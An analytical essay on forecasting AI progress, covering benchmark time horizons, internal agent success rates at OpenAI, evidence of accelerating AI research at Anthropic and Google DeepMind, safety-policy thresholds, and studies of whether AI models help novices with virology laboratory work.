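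RE-Bench, a benchmark METR introduced in November 2024, has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on graphics chips. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. When agents and human experts each had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

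The forecasters first extrapolated RE-Bench scores to the date when agents would match the best human experts. Then they listed what such agents might still lack. They might fail on longer projects or in very large codebases, need someone to supply clear feedback, have trouble with several projects that affect each other, lack specialized skills, or cost too much. For each gap, the forecasters estimated how many extra months of progress it would take to close once agents had closed the earlier ones. Finally, they allowed for AI tools speeding up the research itself. In simplified form:

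arrival date = saturation date + (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / s

Each g is the time needed to close one gap at the old pace of research, and s is the average speed-up. Suppose RE-Bench saturates in June 2026 and the gaps add up to 16 months. The superhuman coder then arrives in October 2027 with no speed-up, or in February 2027 if AI doubles the pace of research. The lead time depends as much on s as on the gaps, and in early 2025 there was very little data on either.

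The method's main strength is in starting from a saturated benchmark and spelling out what is still missing. But the size of each gap is a judgment, so people who agree on the list of gaps can still disagree by years about the total.

The full forecast can't be scored yet. The scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and outsiders can't date the starting event because no comparable recent RE-Bench scores appear to be public. Of the gaps that can be checked, the one in task length has closed quickly. METR's results on open-ended tasks suggest that models still need feedback, and OpenAI's data below suggest that they still find specialized engineering difficult.

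AI 2027 also implied dates for other benchmark results, and readers began checking them within months. In a LessWrong forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another pointed out that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that within the year.

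Both were right that the scenario was running late. The best SWE-bench Verified score in November was 80.9%, although the test's faulty tasks may have kept it down. The 80% horizon passed three hours by April 2026, and at METR's latest doubling time it would have reached four hours around the start of June. That is about 14 months after the scenario's publication, compared with the nine it predicted, or roughly 65% of the predicted speed. Todd gives a range of 70 to 90% for events in the scenario as a whole.

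However, the effect on research seems to have come early. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, places several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If so, the time between good benchmark scores and faster research was shorter than the scenario implied. One explanation is that a company can speed up its research without a superhuman coder, because agents that still have several gaps can do a great deal if researchers step in when they get stuck.

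### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on this. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether each task succeeded, and estimate how long it would have taken a person. Success rates rose between January and July across several task lengths. Over the last six months of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

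A second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimated how often agents finished without any help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
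| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates behind these averages vary widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are ordinary jobs at an AI company, and a single time horizon would not accurately describe how well agents do either one.

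OpenAI warned that the change since March can't be attributed to better models alone, because researchers may also have changed which tasks they give agents. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress, but they may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate it. Some of the tasks where a researcher stepped in might have succeeded without help, so the unaided success rates may be too low.

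OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Human direction probably explains most of this apparent discrepancy, since a researcher can correct an agent several times during a long task and still save days of work.

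Researchers find the agents useful. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. OpenAI attributes the recent increase partly to more expensive models, so agents didn't necessarily do four times as much work. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

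People still chose what to work on, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

### A 33-fold gap

Three days after OpenAI's second report, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style 80% horizons and compared these with horizons based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. When he matched each company's data to its own models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The best model from any company on 1 September 2026 had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's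 internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible because it is close to the 16 minutes obtained by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two October success rates above, using each band's geometric midpoint. The same fit gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes.

Naam answers three objections to the argument, and each affects the size of the gap.

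First, the ECI isn't the ideal measure for this purpose. Ho and colleagues' earlier formula for turning capability scores into horizons worked well for GPT-5, but the models of September 2026 were far beyond the range where METR could check it. The measured 80% horizon reached three hours in April, and extrapolating directly from that at a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about seven and a half hours on 1 September. That is less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours, so converting ECI scores into horizons probably inflates his largest ratios. But there is still a gap, because seven and a half hours is 38 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

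The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, and one reanalysis of METR's data estimated that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high. If that is right, correcting them would shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. A comparison at 50% avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's March success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, while METR had just measured Opus 4.6 at 9 to 12 hours, 11 to 14 times as long.

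That last comparison sets an Anthropic model against work at OpenAI, which raises the second objection, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. This could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, which use OpenAI's and Google's own models. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's agents do better on real research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the work doesn't include success rates by task length, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam criticizes Anthropic for this and asks it to publish data like OpenAI's.

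The third objection is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to fix a problem on a machine the agent can't reach. METR checks the quality of its tasks before using them, so its suite should contain far fewer of these. The table below uses invented shares of impossible tasks in both bands to show how OpenAI's October horizons would change.

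| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 15% | 3 h 31 min | 34 min |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 77 min |

At 30%, the 80% horizon is almost five times as long, and Naam's 33-fold gap falls to about sevenfold. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks, because if they make up more than 20% of tasks at every length, even a perfect agent never reaches 80% success. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap at 80% but less of it at 50%.

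The gap may also come partly from how METR measures task length. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project before, and it says these times probably overstate how long the same work takes someone who knows the project well. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher familiar with the code, an hour in its data contains more work than an hour in METR's. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. These differences are part of what Naam means by the messiness of real work, and none of them is an error in either dataset.

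Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The two bands in OpenAI's data give this some support, since the 80% horizon they imply rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. But the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, which is fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. The 50% figure deserves more weight because it lies at or near the task lengths OpenAI reported, while the 80% figure requires extending the curve down to tasks about a tenth as long. A forecaster using METR's trend would have somewhat overestimated how quickly agents would improve at OpenAI's research tasks, but taking the horizon itself as the length of job a researcher could hand over would have been wrong by a factor of about ten.

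## Capability indices and the acceleration of 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. It judged that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. If METR is right, forecasts that assume the old pace will also predict every other capability later than it arrives.

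To detect an acceleration in AI progress, forecasters check whether scores have started rising faster on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models from different years on one scale. A single benchmark can't show an acceleration because its scores rise fastest in the middle of the range and slow near the top, whatever the pace of progress.

### How to find a bend in the line

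Ho and colleagues, whose statistical model underlies the ECI, also wrote a procedure for detecting an acceleration. It keeps only the models that set a record when released and fits two straight lines to their capabilities over time. The fit also determines the date where the lines meet, called the breakpoint. A second slope at least twice the first counts as an acceleration.

Some delay in detecting an acceleration is unavoidable. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace doubles. The frontier will be 1.2 points above the old trend after one month, 3.5 points after three months and 7 points after six. Models usually score a few points above or below any trend, so the first months of a doubling look much like one unusually good model.

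The team tested the procedure on simulated data in which capability growth speeds up in a chosen year and new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the procedure detected a doubling in the rate of growth two to three months after it began. It detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

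The procedure also gives many false alarms. In data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an observer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that progress has doubled, an alarm raises that chance to only 23%, even if the procedure never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation. Real benchmarks are also less orderly than the invented ones, because their makers don't raise the difficulty at a constant rate.

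On real data up to late 2025, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, just below the procedure's threshold for reporting a change. The timing agrees with METR's time horizons, which also began to grow faster in 2024.

### What the public scores show

The best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, held the record at 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. Epoch AI soon found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

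We can see how far ahead of the trend these scores were by starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and adding 14 points a year.

| Model | Score | Expected on trend | Points ahead | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 169 | 165 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 174 | 168 | 6 | 5½ |

If GPT-5, the starting point, was itself two points above the trend, each model is almost two months further ahead. The trend also includes some models from 2026, so any recent acceleration has already made it a little steeper.

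If the rate of progress had doubled in October 2025, the frontier would have reached about 183 by early November 2026, nine points above the actual record. A speed-up of 1.4 times would have put it at about 174, which roughly matches the record. The public scores therefore suggest that progress across the industry has sped up, but by much less than a factor of two.

They could also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz grants that, judging by public models alone, progress arguably jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model trained with more computation than the trend predicted. In that case, progress could slow again once computation returned to its trend. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its internal benchmarks, which would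 inflate the model's score.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to evidence the public did not have. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

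METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models that Anthropic has not released.

| Estimate from AECI | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
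|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is higher for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The 1.4 matches the rough calculation from public ECI scores, but the two are hardly independent because they cover many of the same models.

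METR's baseline begins in March 2024, around the time of the earlier acceleration that Ho and colleagues found, so the doubling is relative to a period when progress was already fast.

The evidence about what caused the acceleration is weaker. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

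If the doubling began in October 2025, the public learned of it 13 months later, much longer than the two or three months the simulations suggest. This was partly because the clearest acceleration was at one company, and partly because some of the models that revealed it were unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's own estimate from about 1.7 times to METR's 1.9. The speed-up surprised even close observers such as Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts had relied heavily on time horizons and who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

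### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

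Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. AI might be keeping progress on its earlier trend while new ideas become harder to find, or it might have started to make a difference only in the autumn. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, so I would give the index more weight until Google DeepMind publishes a newer one. The company's October report is also good evidence that having AI write most of the code isn't enough to double the pace of progress.

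The two companies' indices are private and may contain different tests, which could explain part of the contrast. Still, a large speed-up at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind would fit METR's smaller figure for all developers.

### From a twofold speed-up to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project greatly shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when there will be a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, the group member with the shortest timelines gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

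They first separated AI's contribution from the rest of the acceleration and estimated a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. By their reckoning, that is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then used several methods to convert the speed-up into a date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
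|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

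The last method begins with many simulated futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. Lifland and colleagues discarded those that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in the rest. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

In the group's August forecasts, even the version with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The February date therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that had just failed a test. It might be better to change the model's structure than to trust its most extreme runs. Lifland and colleagues explored possible reasons for the failure but reached no strong conclusions.

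The filter also treats 1.7 as if it were a measurement. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, even if the 80% is exactly right. Several of the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a better argument that the speed-up, if real, is a big change. Capability depends on both better methods and more computing power. If better methods normally supply half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses a range of two to three.

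Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of the work, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much work. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times.

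This close match is less convincing than it looks, because the range would be 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9 if work counted for only a third of research output. Staff reports are also a poor check. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier research had found that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

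The largest weakness in the 2027 forecast is probably the type of task. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, but a company that replaced its researchers with AI would also need it to choose good problems and notice misleading results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's suite. A doubling of progress on tasks with clear answers may therefore bring a much smaller improvement in research judgment.

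### Whether "twice as fast" means anything

Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. If he is right, benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so nobody can say that progress has doubled.

The size of an ECI point depends on the curve that turns capability into a benchmark score. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 50% to 73% in one year and to 95% in the next. The table shows the two gains in percentage points, then in capability as calculated with the ECI's logistic curve and with another standard curve, score = 1 − exp(−e^x), where x is capability.

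| Scale | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Second year relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23 | 22 | 0.96 times |
| Logistic curve | 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.96 times |
| Alternative curve | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.30 times |

The same scores can be interpreted as showing no acceleration, a doubling or something in between. An index with many overlapping tests narrows the possible interpretations, but only if we assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

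Time horizons don't solve the problem. The horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so if hours were the true measure of capability, that step would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in time horizons can describe the same progress.

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, but he worries more about the choice of tests. Benchmark makers want to separate the current best models, and since 2024 they have produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. He calculates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The 2024 bend could partly reflect this change in the tests. METR's time horizons might not independently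 confirm the bend, because their growth sped up at about the point where models moved from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

The same thing could have happened in 2026, when developers and outside groups released many harder tests. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers different analysis choices, but it can't cover every way of stretching the scale.

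### Measuring progress by what it replaces

The best reply to Lewis is to use the index only to decide when two models are equally capable. For example, a new model might match what the methods of 2024 could have achieved with 50 times as much computation. That comparison stays true however the scale is stretched, because equal scores stay equal. The computation that better methods save then becomes a natural unit of progress, and "twice as fast" has a definite meaning.

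In practice, the measurement is very imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no fall to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they use to calibrate the estimate. If methods improved twice as fast, the fall would be 36-fold a year, still within that range. A company with its own training data could measure progress more precisely, since it can run old and new methods side by side.

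Another reply is to tie index points to outcomes that people already measure, such as revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. If the 2025 growth corresponds to a rise of 14 ECI points, each point corresponds to about 12% more revenue. At that ratio, eightfold growth corresponds to about 19 points a year, or 1.3 times the 2025 pace.

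Most of this increase in revenue growth may come from adding together companies that grow at different rates, so it is weaker support for a moderate acceleration than it looks. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with 10% grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue also depends on prices, sales and the supply of chips. It is useful for checking whether higher scores matter to customers, but it is a poor way to date a change in research speed.

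### A slope as a trigger in a safety policy

At least one company formally treats the speed of progress as a warning sign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include AI.

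The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. The policy defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. For example, if better methods and more computation normally have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computation each year, a doubling would be equivalent to an increase of about 81-fold in one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to total progress in capability, not to researchers' productivity.

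The choice of baseline matters here too. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the pace after April 2024 would already have been nearly double the earlier rate, before AI was doing much research. Using the fastest sustained period as the baseline sets a higher bar.

For models past the threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports. It says it remains free to pause development if it thinks that is appropriate.

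Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

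In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR's uncertainty interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A trigger of this kind needs a rule, set in advance, for what the company will do when the threshold lies inside the interval.

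## Virology tests and the risk of biological misuse

AI companies' safety policies also set thresholds for biology. The fear is that AI would greatly increase the number of people who could deliberately start an epidemic. Nobody can observe that shift directly, because anyone who gained the ability would probably hide it, so analysts can't calculate the lead time between high test scores and the shift, as they can for coding or hacking. They can still ask whether high scores meant that AI made people better at laboratory work, and whether companies were right to act on the scores before anyone knew if it did.

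### Models against virologists

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 279 questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of them require images, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The VCT therefore measures knowledge that would be useful for misuse, not the ability to carry it out.

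Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds at most about 6% of the time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they averaged 22.2%. The strict scoring lowers this average. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each one correctly 78% of the time would score about 22%.

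*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties. Models had therefore already passed expert level, the threshold that mattered most, when the VCT came out, and nobody had been able to watch the scores approach it.

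### What experts expected

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, completed shortly before the o3 result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked how 13 hypothetical AI capabilities would change that probability. If AI had a score like o3's, matching the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

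Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute study expected that AI would not match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier than those participants had forecast.

The fivefold increase in risk is much harder to check. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, offers one clue. It reports a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, conducted after August 2025. By then the condition had been met for months, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were mostly different people, some may not have known about o3's score, and companies had added safeguards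 in the meantime, all of which could explain why the estimate didn't rise. But people may also overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 1.5%.

### Novices at a computer

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Early studies found little uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that no study comparing AI with ordinary internet access had yet found a significant increase in risk. In one of these studies, from the RAND Corporation, 45 participants drew up attack plans, and experts scored the plans of groups with AI no higher than those of groups without it.

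Zhang and colleagues found that AI models from 2025 had a large effect on novices' accuracy. They gave tasks from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some participants worked with several AI models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

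On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%. The fivefold gain depends partly on the strict scoring, which counts a question as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If each question had six statements, each judged independently, the gain would correspond to a rise from 61% to 81% in the share of statements judged correctly.

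The VCT result also comes from only ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned only the other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds and did the coding and design tasks. On one long design task, the group without AI scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received a published paper containing the key method, which left less for AI to add.

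On most benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices using AI. This suggests the novices often ignored good advice or asked for it badly, habits that could matter even more in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of that was a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that together modeled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Staff gave no technical help, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

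| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Finished the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task, all data pooled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result surprised most people who had forecast it. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and generalist forecasters with strong track records came closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

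Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results don't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but they make a fivefold increase very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

Hong and colleagues also found signs of a smaller benefit. They divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The pooled estimate of 1.42 comes from an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned result. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all on a typical task.

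### Why the two settings disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The interval for the computer tasks begins at 2.63, just above the end of the laboratory interval at 2.62. (The first is a ratio of odds and the second a ratio of success rates, but the two are similar when success is rare.) Participants in both studies also used models of the same generation.

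The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos can show the hand movements. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI also came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

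Hong and colleagues add that experts wrote the questions in tests such as the VCT. A novice may leave out a crucial detail that an expert would mention, then follow bad advice that an expert would spot. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. Still, people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, so heavier use would not have been enough.

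*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November reanalysis of chat transcripts and notebooks from the AI group, attributes more of the failure to the models. It looked at one core task that starts with a planning decision, which people can make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 participants as making the right choice, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested poor hand skills. However, many had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate from that point could have been as high as 41%.

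The 29 may have been more careful and more likely to succeed anyway, so 41% doesn't show how the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked at SecureBio and RAND, also find that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. SecureBio helped make the VCT and has some interest in defending its relevance. Even so, the reanalysis shows a problem with the test, because in 2025 models could outscore virologists on it and still give a beginner the wrong answer to a question that required no hand skills.

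### Predicting uplift from scores

A trial is too slow to repeat for every new model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to estimate uplift from benchmark scores. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a value of 1 means that AI made no difference. They would then fit a regression of this form:

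U = b₁·BM₁ + b₂·BM₂ + … + bₙ·BMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each b is a weight that the regression estimates from the trials. With these weights, evaluators could predict a new model's uplift as soon as they had its scores, and run a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a threshold. They could also use the regression to identify the benchmarks that best predict uplift, which would be the closest thing to leading indicators for biology.

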